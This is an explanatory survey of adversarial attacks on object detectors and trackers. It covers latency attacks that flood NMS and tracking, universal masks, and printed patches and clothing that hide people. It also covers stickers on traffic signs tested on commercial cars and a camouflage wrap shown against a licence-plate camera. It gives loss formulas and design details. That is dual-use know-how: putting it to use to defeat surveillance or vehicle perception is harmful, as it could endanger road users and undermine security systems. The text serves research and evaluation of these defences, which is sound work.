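Here cᵢ is the confidence of candidate i, 0.25 is the threshold, and σ is a function that rises from 0 to 1. A candidate with a confidence of 0.05 adds almost nothing to the sum, one at 0.24 adds 0.38, one at 0.26 adds 0.62, and one at 0.90 adds almost 1, so the four add up to 2.0. If the attack raises their confidences to 0.30, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.92, the sum becomes 3.9.

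The spread term is the horizontal and vertical variance of the box centres, with more weight on boxes with higher confidence scores. Four phantoms at horizontal positions 48, 50, 51 and 52 may merge into one track, whereas phantoms at 10, 40, 60 and 90 should start four. Variance is an imperfect guide to the number of tracks, since two pairs at 10 and 90 have a higher variance than four evenly separated boxes but might produce only two tracks. The group did not test the attack without the spread term, so it is unclear how much it helps.

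The smooth count alone did not work well on RT-DETR, so the group replaced it with a term that pushes every candidate's confidence towards 0.55.

The main tests used a universal mask for each detector and budget on 593 driving frames not used in the optimisation. They ran on a Jetson AGX Orin, with a deadline of 33 ms per frame. The table gives the median combined time for detector and tracker, relative to clean images, and the share of frames that missed the deadline. OC-SORT is a second tracker that takes longer to do matching.

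| Detector | Tracker | Slowdown at 8/255 | Missed | Slowdown at 32/255 | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10-n | ByteTrack | 1.47× | 0% | 6.90× | 62% |
| YOLOv10-n | OC-SORT | 2.11× | 0% | 13.54× | 100% |
| YOLO26-n | ByteTrack | 1.18× | 0% | 3.10× | 0% |
| YOLO26-n | OC-SORT | 1.37× | 0% | 5.09× | 72% |
| RT-DETR-l | ByteTrack | 1.09× | 0% | 1.90× | 26% |
| RT-DETR-l | OC-SORT | 1.11× | 0% | 2.19× | 78% |

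The attack slowed every combination at the usual budget of 8/255 but caused no missed deadlines. The severe results required a budget of 32/255, which lets each pixel value change by up to an eighth of the full brightness range. DeepOCSORT, a tracker that also compares the objects' appearance, did about as badly as OC-SORT, with a 13.15-fold slowdown when paired with YOLOv10-n.

BoT-SORT, which first corrects for camera movement, missed deadlines even when the attack had almost no effect. When it ran on YOLOv10-n's detections, it missed 7% of deadlines at a perturbation budget of 4/255, where the slowdown was only 1%, and 12% at 8/255. Most of those misses therefore occurred because the tracker was already too slow for the hardware.

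RT-DETR's limit of 300 candidates did not always prevent the tracker from slowing down. In another run at 8/255 on the same frames, the attack raised RT-DETR's detections from 22.8 to 65.4 per frame and slowed ByteTrack by a factor of 2.22, the largest tracker slowdown among the three detectors. The total time rose by only 22%, because RT-DETR takes up most of it. Gu and colleagues trained separate masks for separate runs, and the total slowdown for RT-DETR with ByteTrack at 8/255 ranged from 1.05 to 1.22 times, so small differences in the table mean little.

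The TrackFlood attack is digital and requires white-box access. Many of its phantoms are implausible on a road, such as chairs, umbrellas and a dining table. A car that discarded irrelevant classes before tracking would avoid some of the extra work. A version of the attack restricted to cars, people and other road users was not tested.

### The same bottleneck, reached by other routes

The computation an attack slows down and the way the attacker triggers the slowdown are separate properties, which Gu and colleagues call the bottleneck and the delivery channel in their survey. NMS and tracking are bottlenecks, while digital noise, projected light and altered memory are delivery channels.

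*SlowPerception* (2024) uses a projector to deliver its perturbation, creating phantom objects that add work for both NMS and the tracker. In physical tests, the average delay was 2.5 seconds, with 1,918 tracks in memory. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 35 metres in that time.

An attacker can also slow NMS without changing the image. *Bit Flip Induced Latency Attacks in Object Detection* (2025) describes an attack that alters the model's parameters by flipping bits in memory. The survey reports a slowdown of up to 20.4 times from 31 flipped bits. This is weight tampering rather than evasion, but it exhausts the same resource, so a delay in NMS could come from either kind of attack.

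### Do the slowdowns hold up in other tests?

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2025), in *Latency NMS Attacks*, re-tested four published attacks on NMS, including Daedalus, Phantom Sponges and Overload. Their evaluation framework, EVADE, covered seven hardware platforms, 15 YOLO models and three export formats (the file formats used to deploy a model). They call the attacks "just fantasy" in their current form, concluding that the attacks do not produce the claimed slowdowns or transfer to other models, and that detection under attack still finishes within the time limits of the tasks that use it.

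The survey describes EVADE's results in more detail. The attacks failed against other YOLO versions and models of other sizes. The masks from Phantom Sponges and a later variant also failed on a new dataset, even when both datasets showed driving scenes. But all four attacks still worked after the same model was converted to another export format, and Overload also worked after conversion to 8-bit numbers. The TrackFlood paper cites EVADE as evidence that several attacks lose most of their effect across hardware platforms, formats and quantization, which is hard to reconcile with the survey's account. The evidence that attacks fail to transfer between models is stronger than the evidence that they fail to transfer between formats.

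Shapira's own results had already suggested that the attack transfers poorly between models. The mask made for YOLOv5 sent only about 10 candidates to NMS in YOLOv3 and 5 in YOLOv4, so it slowed neither model. A mask optimised on all three models slowed all three, but the attacker needed access to each of them.

EVADE provides less direct evidence on hardware. It measures how long NMS takes for various numbers of artificial boxes, rather than timing every attack on every platform, and compares these times with limits of 100 to 500 ms. On a GPU, NMS stayed within these limits for every reachable number of boxes. On a CPU, it could take 2 seconds with YOLOv5 but stayed below 500 ms with YOLOv8. YOLOv8 passes at most about 8,000 candidates to NMS, compared with 25,000 for YOLOv5, so it creates only about a tenth as many pairs.

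Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of time limit. The 62 ms per frame under Phantom Sponges is too slow to keep up with a camera at 30 frames per second, but well within a 100 ms limit. Overload's 230 ms on the Jetson NX would break the 100 ms limit but meet the 500 ms one. EVADE tested only attacks on NMS, so its results don't show whether SlowTrack or TrackFlood would work on other hardware.

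### When a delay becomes a failure

A large slowdown in one stage can have little effect on the whole system. The survey gives a simple model for stages that run one after another. If one stage normally takes a fraction f of the total time, and an attack makes that stage A times slower, the whole system becomes

1 + f(A − 1)

times slower. With a normal total time T and a deadline D, the system misses the deadline only if

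A > 1 + (D/T − 1) / f

The Phantom Sponges videos fit this model. NMS normally took 3 of the 24.7 ms per frame, so f was 0.12, and the attack made it 13.5 times slower. The model predicts a total slowdown of 1 + 0.12 × 12.5 = 2.5, which matches the measured slowdown. On this hardware, NMS would have to become about 4 times slower for the detector to miss a 33 ms deadline, and 26 times slower for it to miss a 100 ms deadline.

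The formula changes if the detector starts on the next frame while the tracker is still working on the last one. A slower tracker then has no effect on the frame rate until it takes longer than the detector. Beyond that point, the tracker alone sets the frame rate, which can fall by nearly the same factor as the tracker's speed.

Delays can also add up. If frames arrive every 33 ms and each takes 62 ms to process, the system falls another 29 ms behind with every frame. Unless it drops frames, it is almost 0.9 seconds late after one second of video. A timeout prevents the backlog, but Shapira and colleagues point out that interrupting detection gives the attacker what they want, because the system loses the results for that frame. If several cameras share a processor, an attack on one can delay the others.

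The effect of a delay depends on how the system responds to late results. Ma and colleagues tested SlowTrack in a simulator with Baidu Apollo, a full driving system. Their abstract gives a crash rate of about 95%, compared with about 30% for earlier latency attacks, but their introduction gives 70% for SlowTrack in two scenarios. Both figures are much higher than the rate for attacks on detection alone, but they apply to one driving system in simulation. A car that slowed down whenever its perception fell behind might avoid many of those crashes, but an attacker could then use the same phantoms to stop it.

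## What is gained and lost by using one mask for every image?

An attacker can compute a new perturbation for every image, or compute one universal mask in advance and add it to all of them. A fresh perturbation usually does more damage, but a mask takes almost no time to apply, so it can keep up with live video. Most of the attacks described earlier that hide or invent objects compute a perturbation for each image, while Phantom Sponges and TrackFlood use masks to slow a system down.

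### Why one mask can work on many images

Universal masks started with image classifiers. In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues showed that a single small perturbation could make a classifier mislabel most natural photographs. According to a survey, *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), masks with a norm of at most 4% of the image's norm fooled leading classifiers on about 80% of images or more. If the brightest value in an image is 255, 4% of the L∞ norm is about 10 brightness levels, close to the common budget of 8. A "universal" mask therefore works on most images, and the share depends on how large the mask is allowed to be.

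Such masks are surprising because each image might be expected to have its own weak points. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that they exist because the boundaries between a classifier's classes are correlated across images, so a step in one direction crosses the boundary near many images.

*Object-fabrication Targeted Attack for Object Detection* (2022) describes masks that make the detectors Faster R-CNN and YOLOv5 report a chosen object, such as a bird, a cat or a person. The object's outline is recognizable in the mask, so the mask may act partly as a faint picture of the object, which would help it work on many backgrounds.

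### Training the mask

The PGD loop described earlier changes one image. To train a universal mask, the attacker keeps a whole set of images fixed and changes only the mask δ:

δₜ₊₁ = Π( δₜ − α · sign( (1/n) Σ ∇L(xᵢ + δₜ) ) )

Here x₁ to xₙ are the training images, and L is a loss that falls as the attack succeeds, such as the objectness loss for an empty list. The attacker averages the gradients over the images, moves every value of the mask one step in the direction that lowers the average loss, and projects the mask back into the budget.

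Suppose brightening one pixel would lower the loss by 3, 1 and 2 on three training images but raise it by 2 on a fourth. The loss falls by 1 on average, so the mask brightens the pixel, even though this weakens the attack on the fourth image. An attacker targeting only that image would darken the pixel instead.

These compromises usually make universal masks weaker than perturbations computed for one image. Any mask within the budget is also an allowed perturbation for each image, so a perfect search on one image would find a perturbation at least as strong as the mask.

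The training images need to resemble the images under attack, because the average covers only the training images. A mask trained on motorways in daylight may have little effect on images of a city street at night. The match may have to be close, since the Phantom Sponges mask failed on new driving scenes in the EVADE tests. Some attacks on classifiers are exceptions. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* describes one that needs only a few images and another, fast-feature-fool, that needs none.

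An attacker can also start from a universal mask and adjust it to each image. Nguyen and colleagues say this can make the mask more effective, but it adds back some of the computing time that the universal mask was meant to save.

### How much weaker is a mask?

TOG allows a fairly direct comparison because it has a vanishing attack for single images and a universal version with the same goal. Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *TOG*, trained one mask per detector on 12,800 images, with up to 50 passes through the set. At each step, the algorithm finds a small addition that pushes the detector towards missing the objects in the current image, adds it to the mask and clips the result. Both versions had the usual budget of about 8/255. The table gives mAP on the full test sets. These results come from an earlier report than the TOG results above, so the vanishing figures differ slightly.

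| Detector | Dataset | Clean | New perturbation per image | Universal mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (Darknet53) | VOC | 83.43% | 0.31% | 14.16% |
| YOLOv3 (MobileNet) | VOC | 72.51% | 0.58% | 20.44% |
| SSD300 | VOC | 78.09% | 5.58% | 31.80% |
| SSD512 | VOC | 79.83% | 9.90% | 46.17% |
| YOLOv3 (Darknet53) | COCO | 54.89% | 0.51% | 12.73% |

The mask removed 83% of the clean mAP on the first detector but 42% on SSD512. With one mask per detector, it is unclear how much of this difference comes from the detectors and how much from the training run.

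U-DOS (universal dense object suppression), which Li, Zhang and Huang published in 2021, also tries to make a detector miss everything. According to *Resilience of Autonomous Vehicle Object Category Detection to Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2021), the method goes through the training images one at a time. For each image, it looks for an extra perturbation that, added to the current mask, leaves the detector with no detections, then updates the mask with that perturbation. The original objective lowered the probabilities of object classes and raised that of a "background" class. The *Resilience* study dropped the background term because some detectors don't output a background probability.

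Li's group measured the result with two "blind degrees", which Nguyen and colleagues define. The image-level blind degree is the share of images in which the detector still reports at least one object above a confidence threshold. The instance-level blind degree is the average number of such objects per image. Despite the name, a low value means the detector is nearly blind.

Suppose every image in a test set has five objects, and a mask hides four in each. The instance-level figure falls from 5 to 1, but the image-level figure stays at 100%. A mask that hid everything in 80% of the images and nothing in the rest would also give an instance-level figure of 1, but an image-level figure of 20%. An intruder who has to cross a camera's view alone would much prefer the second mask. The mAP figures for TOG can't distinguish these cases.

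### What the attacker gains in speed

On the MobileNet version of YOLOv3, TOG took 0.37 seconds to compute a vanishing perturbation for one image. Chow and colleagues spent 8 hours training the universal mask, but applying it to an image took 0.00136 seconds. At 0.37 seconds per image, 8 hours is enough to compute about 78,000 separate perturbations, which would cover 43 minutes of video at 30 frames per second. For a smaller collection of images, the mask takes more computing time in total.

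Using one mask for every image lets the attacker do the work beforehand. TOG takes about 0.37 seconds to compute a new perturbation, and a camera running at 30 frames per second records 11 frames in that time. Some systems run more slowly. Nguyen and colleagues give at least 10 frames per second for traffic monitoring and 2 to 3 for watching people walk through an area. TOG could produce about 2.7 new perturbations per second on the same hardware, so it might just keep up with a camera running at 2 to 3 frames per second. Daedalus takes minutes per image, which is too slow even for that camera.

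An attacker can also work quickly without a shared mask by training a generator network to produce a perturbation for each new image in a single pass. The survey by Nguyen's group cites tests in which one such method, UEA, took at most 0.05 seconds per image, fast enough for 20 frames per second.

Chow and colleagues call their universal attack "black-box" because the attacker doesn't need to consult the detector when applying the mask. But they trained each mask on the detector it was meant to fool, which requires white-box access. *Defense against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2017) also notes that attackers can apply precomputed masks on the fly to images they have never seen.

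### Why equal budgets can mean different things

A fair comparison between two attacks requires perturbations of similar size, but published budgets don't ensure this. Winter and colleagues found that attacks define the budget ε differently. In EBAD, the mislabelling attack mentioned earlier, ε is the largest change allowed to any value in the final image. In CAA, which also changes the labels of nearby objects so that the scene stays plausible, ε limits only each step of the optimisation, so the total change can exceed it. With ε = 10, EBAD changed no value by more than 10 brightness levels, while the largest change under CAA averaged 43.5. OSFD, which distorts the features inside the network, reached 7 levels with ε = 5. Phantom Sponges sets its budget in the L2 norm, so its default of 70 is not a number of brightness levels.

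To estimate how visible the perturbations would be to people, Winter and colleagues used LPIPS, which compares the features an image classifier computes for two images. They looked at samples and judged that perturbations scoring below 0.2 were hardly visible and those above 0.3 left visible artefacts. These thresholds are a rule of thumb, since they did not run a study with viewers.

The table lists their measurements for attacked VOC images, ordered from least to most visible by LPIPS, with the mAP of an undefended YOLOv3. YOLOv3's mAP on clean images was 75.8%. The L2 norms use pixel values from 0 to 255.

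| Attack | Published ε | L∞ | L2 | LPIPS | mAP under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBAD | 10 | 10 | 4,224 | 0.11 | 22.0% |
| CAA | 10 | 43.5 | 4,797 | 0.13 | 12.3% |
| OSFD | 5 | 7 | 8,256 | 0.20 | 6.6% |
| Phantom Sponges | 70 | 90 | 9,746 | 0.23 | 63.7% |
| CAA | 30 | 56.1 | 9,464 | 0.31 | 6.0% |
| EBAD | 30 | 30 | 12,339 | 0.40 | 19.3% |
| EBAD | 50 | 50 | 20,282 | 0.62 | 18.1% |

Sorting the attacks by L2 gives the same order as sorting by LPIPS except for one swap, but sorting by L∞ gives a very different order. The group concludes that L2 may be a better limit than L∞ for attacks meant to stay unnoticed. But these are averages, and individual images differ widely. For CAA with ε = 30, LPIPS had a mean of 0.31 and a standard deviation of 0.13, so the same setting can produce a perturbation that is hard to see in one photograph and obvious in another.

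The group's main example against L∞ is OSFD, which has the lowest L∞ norm but a higher LPIPS than EBAD at ε = 10. Part of this contrast comes from resizing. OSFD resizes each image during the attack, and the benchmark measures L∞ at that size but measures L2 and LPIPS after resizing the image back. VOC photographs are at most 500 by 500 pixels, or 750,000 colour values. If no value changed by more than 7, the L2 norm could not exceed 7 × √750,000, or about 6,060. OSFD's average is 8,256, so some of the measured change must come from the resizing.

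### How strong are attacks of similar visibility?

EBAD and CAA with ε = 10 are about equally visible. CAA reduced mAP to 12.3%, compared with 22.0% for EBAD, but took 84 seconds per image rather than 17. OSFD took 44 seconds and reached almost the lowest mAP in the table, while its changes stayed around the limit of what Winter and colleagues could see. They rank it as the most effective attack overall, mainly because it also works on other detectors, which a later section covers.

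A larger perturbation did not always help the attacker much. In EBAD, raising ε from 10 to 50 badly distorted the images, increasing LPIPS from 0.11 to 0.62, but lowered mAP only from 22.0% to 18.1%. An attacker using EBAD would therefore do better to keep ε small.

Phantom Sponges, the only universal attack in the benchmark, was slightly more visible than OSFD but left mAP at 63.7%. Comparing the two overstates how much strength an attacker loses by using one mask, because Phantom Sponges is designed to preserve the real detections while adding phantoms. The benchmark has no attack designed purely to hide objects, so the TOG results are the better guide to that loss.

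### Who can change the pixels?

All these attacks are digital. The attacker changes the pixels after the camera has recorded them and before the detector reads them, which requires control of the image file, the connection or the computer.

In the simplest case, someone uploads a photograph to a website that scans for banned goods. They control every pixel and have no deadline, so even 84 seconds per image is no obstacle. They have little reason to accept a weaker universal mask unless they want to alter thousands of images or give the mask to people who can't compute their own perturbations.

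A mask is better suited to a compromised video link, because an attacker who has broken into the network between a surveillance camera and its detector has to alter each frame as it passes. The attacker can also record footage from that camera, which gives them representative training images. A fixed camera makes this even easier, because the background hardly changes.

But an attacker with that much control could replay old footage of an empty corridor. This would hide an intruder from the detector and the guards, whereas a mask leaves the intruder visible to anyone watching. A mask makes more sense if only software watches the video, or if the live picture shows something a replay would get wrong, such as a clock or a door that guards can check. An attacker who controls the computer running the detector could edit the list of boxes, which is even easier.

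The perturbation also has to work after any processing the image goes through before it reaches the detector. Winter and colleagues tested AFOG, an attack on transformer-based detectors, against DETR. DETR's mAP was 13.23% on attacked images at the size used in the attack. When they resized those images to their original dimensions, it rose to 66.56%, compared with 80.3% on clean images. Websites often resize and compress uploads, and video links usually compress frames, so a perturbation that works in a laboratory may lose much of its effect unless the attacker allows for these steps.

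A car's camera usually sends its images over an internal connection, so a digital attacker would first have to break into the vehicle's electronics. Without that access, an attacker has to change what the camera sees, for example with a printed patch.

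## Do printed patches and patterns work on real cameras?

Printed patches can hide people and signs from real cameras, but mostly when the attacker has prepared for the detector and simulated the distances and angles involved. Success rates fall when other researchers vary those conditions or try the patches on commercial products. The 2018 stop-sign posters and stickers described earlier showed that printed paper can fool a detector. Later work moved from flat signs, which all look alike, to people, whose clothes fold as they walk.

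### What a print has to survive

An attacker chooses what to print on a patch but doesn't control the pixel values that reach the detector. The printer gets some colours wrong, the light changes, and the camera blurs the pattern and adds noise. The patch's size and angle in the image depend on the camera's position.

Attackers prepare for this by simulating such changes while they optimise the patch, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). Training a universal mask means averaging the loss over many images. EOT averages over random transformations as well:

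minimise over p: 𝔼ₓ,ₜ [ L( A(x, t(p)) ) ]

Here p is the patch, t is a random transformation such as a rotation or a change of brightness, and A(x, t(p)) is the image x with the transformed patch pasted in. L is a loss that falls as the attack succeeds, and 𝔼 is the average. Every simulated change must be differentiable so that the gradient can pass from the detector's output back to the patch's pixels.

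Suppose one patch lowers a person's score to 0.1 when the patch is upright but only to 0.8 when it is tilted, while a second patch lowers the score to 0.3 in both positions. The averages are 0.45 and 0.3, so the second patch is better under EOT. With a confidence threshold of 0.4, the second patch hides the person in both positions, while the first does so only when upright.

Simulation makes a patch robust only to the changes it includes. For the best-known attack on person detectors, *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) rotated the patch by up to 20 degrees each way, varied its size, brightness and contrast, and added noise. It did not simulate folds, or a person turning sideways so that the camera sees the patch at a slant.

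Their full loss has three terms:

L = α·L_nps + β·L_tv + L_obj

L_obj is the highest objectness score in the image, which the attack lowers to hide the person. L_nps, the non-printability score, measures how far each pixel of the patch is from the nearest colour the printer can produce, and adds up these distances. L_tv, the total variation, penalises sharp differences between neighbouring pixels:

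L_tv = Σ √( (pᵢ,ⱼ − pᵢ₊₁,ⱼ)² + (pᵢ,ⱼ − pᵢ,ⱼ₊₁)² )

On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, each pixel adds 1.41 to this sum in a checkerboard of single black and white pixels, but only 0.014 in a smooth gradient with steps of 0.01. The weights α and β, which the group chose by trial and error, set how much attack strength to give up for a pattern that prints well.

Smoothness matters because a camera can't record fine detail from far away. If a person 170 cm tall is 100 pixels tall in the image, a patch 40 cm wide is about 24 pixels wide. Each pixel averages the colours over 1.7 cm of the print, so a fine checkerboard would turn plain grey.

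### From DPatch to a patch that hides people

DPatch, an early patch attack on detectors, can be placed anywhere in the image and does not have to touch the objects it is meant to hide. The attacker optimises the patch as if it were the only object in the image, so that the detector reports the patch and misses everything else. *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023), a survey, reports that patches trained on YOLO lowered its mAP from 65.70% to 0.02%.

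Such figures may not hold for a printable patch. Labarbarie, Chan-Hon-Tong and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking and deeper analysis of adversarial patch attack on object detectors*, point out that DPatch never restricts its pixel values to the range an image can hold. They re-tested it on YOLOv2 with that restriction, along with two later patches that also work at a distance from the objects. Each patch measured 100 by 100 pixels and sat in the top-left corner of a 416-by-416 image. They used only photographs in which no relevant object touched the patch.

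The table gives average precision for the class "person". The scores exclude false boxes on the patch itself, except in the first column of results.

| Patch | Training position, all boxes | Training position | Other network weights | Opposite corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.13% | 76.13% | 76.13% | 80.01% |
| DPatch | 71.42% | 75.01% | 75.25% | 77.87% |
| Lee et al. | 10.56% | 74.36% | 75.42% | 78.73% |
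| Saha et al. | 59.36% | 59.47% | 75.55% | 75.87% |

The patch by Lee's group lowered YOLOv2's score to 10.56%, but nearly all of that fall came from false detections on the patch itself. YOLOv2 still found the people elsewhere in the image. The patch by Saha's group did hide people away from the patch, lowering average precision by about 17 points. The fall shrank to 4 points when the patch was moved to the opposite corner, and to less than 1 point on a YOLO with different weights. This test was digital, so printing and filming the patch could only have made the attack harder.

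Thys and colleagues instead made a patch of about 40 by 40 cm for a person to hold in front of their body. People are harder to hide than stop signs because their clothes, build and posture vary, so the group trained the patch on many photographs of pedestrians. The detector located each person in the photographs, and software then pasted the patch at a fixed position on the body.

They compared several objectives on the test photographs by counting how many people YOLOv2 still detected at a threshold of 0.4.

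| Patch | People still detected |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Random noise | 87.14% |
| Lowers the class score | 77.58% |
| Lowers objectness × class score | 39.31% |
| Lowers objectness | 26.46% |

The result without a patch is 100% because the group took the detector's own output on the clean photographs as the correct answer. The random patch serves as a control and shows that covering part of the body with any busy square makes the detector miss about 13% of people, so only the additional misses come from the optimised pattern.

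Lowering the class score tended to replace "person" with another class. One patch that lowered both the class and objectness scores ended up looking like a teddy bear, and the detector labelled it as one. An alarm that responds only to people would still not go off, but an attacker who wants no box at all does better by lowering objectness.

There is much less evidence that the printed version works. Thys and colleagues filmed people holding the patch and judged that it worked "quite well", but they gave no success rate. They also found that the patch had to be in the right place on the body, and that it often failed in the digital test when it was off-centre.

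### From cardboard to clothing

A flat square is awkward to carry and easy for a guard to notice. The adversarial T-shirt put the pattern on fabric, which folds as the wearer moves. To account for the folds, its designers printed a checkerboard on a shirt, filmed people moving in it and measured how the squares bent from frame to frame. They then applied the same distortions to candidate patterns during optimisation, in effect adding recorded folds to the transformations in EOT. Quartz's *Anti-surveillance t-shirts don’t fool security cameras* reported that the shirt worked 63% of the time in the physical world. At that rate the detector still finds the wearer more than a third of the time, and several seconds of video give it many chances.

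Another study from the same period, known as the "invisibility cloak", also put adversarial patterns on clothes. In both designs, a single pattern on the chest is weak against cameras to the side or behind, which capture little or none of it.

All-over textures cover the whole garment with a repeating pattern. The attacker optimises the texture so that any piece of it should work, whether the camera sees the back, a sleeve or half of the front. A tailor can also cut the cloth without lining up the pattern. Hu and colleagues took this approach with AdvTexture, in *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*. In *PADetBench*, Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024) found AdvTexture to be the most effective of the attacks on person detectors that they compared.

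Most of these patterns have strong, clashing colours that people notice. Natural-looking patches are meant to avoid this. The attacker searches only among images that could pass for ordinary designs, as with the generated company logos described earlier. This leaves fewer patterns to choose from, so a natural-looking patch can at best equal the strongest unrestricted patch.

### On the lens, and from the right angle

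An attacker can also stick a translucent pattern on the camera's lens. Li, Schmidt and Kolter presented one such method in 2019 as "adversarial camera stickers". The sticker is much too close to be in focus, so a small dot on it becomes a soft stain over a larger part of the image. For each pixel the effect is roughly

x′ = (1 − a)·x + a·c

where c is the colour of the dot and a its opacity at that point. A black dot with an opacity of 0.3 darkens a pixel from 200 to 140. An opaque dot would simply block light, which would be easier to notice.

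Like a universal mask, a lens patch changes every frame in the same way and needs no access to the objects in view. It avoids the problems of distance and angle that affect a printed shirt. But the patch appears as blurred stains, which can't form the fine patterns of a digital mask. The attacker also has to reach the camera and could then cover or turn it instead, so a translucent patch is worthwhile mainly when the picture has to keep looking normal.

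A pattern could also change with the viewing angle. An ordinary print uses one image for every angle, so its design has to be a compromise. A lenticular print, the kind of ridged plastic used for postcards that seem to move, shows different images from different directions. With three images, each would have to work over only 40 degrees instead of 120. The images share the same surface, though, so each has less detail, and a passing camera would capture a mixture of two as it crossed from one zone to the next. A screen on a car could switch patterns without losing detail, but its controller would need the camera's position.

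A T-shirt is much smaller than a real stop sign, which limits how well an adversarial stop sign printed on it can work. Two pedestrians can form a larger sign by each wearing part of the pattern, but the parts line up only from the viewpoint of an approaching car. This is harder to arrange than sticking a poster to a wall, because the pedestrians have to stand in the right places relative to the car.

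### One set of conditions for every patch

Outdoor tests are hard to compare because the sun, the camera and the person vary between tests. Lian and colleagues avoided this problem by testing 23 published attacks in CARLA, a driving simulator. Their main data set has 7,200 images for each attack, covering ten kinds of weather, eight directions around the object, two camera heights and five distances. They ran 48 detectors on the same scenes with and without the adversarial patterns.

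Each attack's score is the relative fall it causes in the detector's recall. If a detector finds 90% of people in ordinary clothes and 72% in patterned ones, the attack scores 20%. Most attacks on person detection scored below 20%. Attacks on vehicle detection did better. The best, such as a camouflage called ACTIVE, scored over 70%, though others scored below 20%.

Lian and colleagues suggest that the vehicle attacks are stronger because their designers optimised them over the vehicle's whole three-dimensional surface. Most person attacks are flat patches that work only under particular conditions. AdvTexture's strong results fit this explanation, since its design takes three dimensions into account.

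The low scores may exaggerate how much the physical conditions matter. The benchmark imports finished patterns and doesn't recompute them for each of the 48 detectors, many of which are newer than the attacks. A patch may therefore fail because its designers optimised it for another model, rather than because of weather or angle. Lian and colleagues say newer detectors and harsher conditions are both likely reasons their results fall short of those in the original papers. The simulator also leaves out the printer and the real camera.

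Labarbarie and colleagues had made a broader criticism in 2022, writing that no published attack had met all the conditions for a realistic threat at once: a strong effect on objects away from the patch, robustness to changes in light and geometry, and success without full access to the model. The first condition matters to an attacker who wants a patch on a wall to make a car fail to detect pedestrians. An intruder who wants to hide only themselves doesn't need it, and so has fewer conditions to meet than the criticism suggests.

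### Stop signs and commercial cars

In the largest test on real products, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) drove four commercial cars from leading brands past stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs carrying adversarial stickers (*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*). They tested the three published hiding attacks that had worked in physical tests on models other than those used to make them, including RP₂, the sticker attack by Eykholt's group. None of the three had public code, so the team rebuilt them with advice from the original developers. They used YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN to compute the stickers.

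One of the four cars could read both kinds of sign and the others only one, giving five pairs of car and sign. Three attacks and two surrogate models brought the total to 30 combinations. The team tested each combination three times, at 5 mph in sunshine on the roof of a car park. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. All four cars displayed the unaltered signs every time.

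| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

The attacks succeeded 6.67% of the time overall, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. Only two combinations worked. Both involved the stop sign and the same car, and both succeeded in all three runs. The attack with the best published record failed in every test, although its designers had reported success against a commercial vehicle. Published transfer rates are therefore a poor guide to whether a particular product is vulnerable.

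Wang and colleagues found a possible reason for many of the failures. They showed a sign to each stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still acted as though the sign were there. These systems store a detected sign with its location and clear it only after the car has passed that location. A single detection is therefore enough for the car to act on a sign, so real signs are harder to hide and false ones are easier to create.

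Suppose a car remembers a sign once it detects it, and has ten independent chances to do so. A sticker that hides the sign 90% of the time has a 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, chance of hiding it throughout the approach. A fake sign that works only 10% of the time has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, chance of registering at least once. Real video frames are not independent, so the actual gap may be smaller, but the fake sign still has the better chance. When Wang and colleagues accounted for this memory, some attacks that had scored about 50–90% on earlier measures scored 6.6% or less, even with white-box access.

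Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the one car without it also resisted all six combinations tried on it. The stickers probably failed to transfer to that car's detector. The slow speed may also have helped the cars. At 5 mph, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the 50 metres to the sign, compared with under 4 seconds at 30 mph, so a sticker on a real road might have fewer chances to fail. The team tried only hiding attacks on the cars, and the low success rate doesn't carry over to fake signs because the same memory would help them.

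*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) had reported that printed signs consistently fooled a commercial car in real driving. This is compatible with the later results, where one car was reliably vulnerable to two attacks and the others to none, because success on one model of car is little evidence of success on another.

### A wrapped Toyota and a Flock camera

In August 2026, the security researcher Bill Swearingen took his anti-surveillance project noRecognition to DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. He had covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris with one of his patterns and drove it past a camera made by Flock Safety, whose cameras detect vehicles and log their licence plates. According to Bitdefender, the camera recorded the car but its detection software logged nothing.

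The demonstration matters because the target was a live commercial camera, and Swearingen presumably had no way to inspect its model. But the reports describe a single public demonstration by the project's own founder, with help from the car channel Donut Media, and mention no independent audit. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* (2026) notes that his material includes little about how the patterns defeat these cameras. One pass can't establish a success rate, so in a convincing test, researchers would alternate the wrapped Yaris with an unwrapped one over many passes, in different light and at different speeds, and publish every log.

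The project had only recently moved beyond simulation. In June, Wilmore's *No Recognition* (2026) reported that much of the work was still in simulation and that Swearingen hoped to try the patterns on real cameras soon. He was then testing against 10 models. By August he was testing against 11 and had run 31.7 million digital tests, according to Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026).

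*DarkCogswell* (2026), a post on the amateur-radio blog hamradio.my that describes the project's research page, lists the 11 models: five person detectors, four face detectors and two face-recognition models. Ten are well-known designs such as YOLOv8 and RetinaFace, and one is a YOLOv5 person detector that the project extracted from the firmware of commercial cameras. The post does not name the cameras' maker, so this test is not evidence about Flock.

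Patterns covering the whole garment prevented detection in 148 of 240 digital tests (61.7%) on the extracted detector, and in 90% on an ordinary YOLOv5. These tests used people who had not appeared in the optimisation. The project also compares each pattern with a plain black garment of the same size, to separate the effect of the pattern from that of covering the body. This is a sensible control, like the random patch used by Thys and colleagues, but hamradio.my gives no black-garment result to compare with the 61.7%. The blog warns that folds and distance could weaken the patterns on real fabric.

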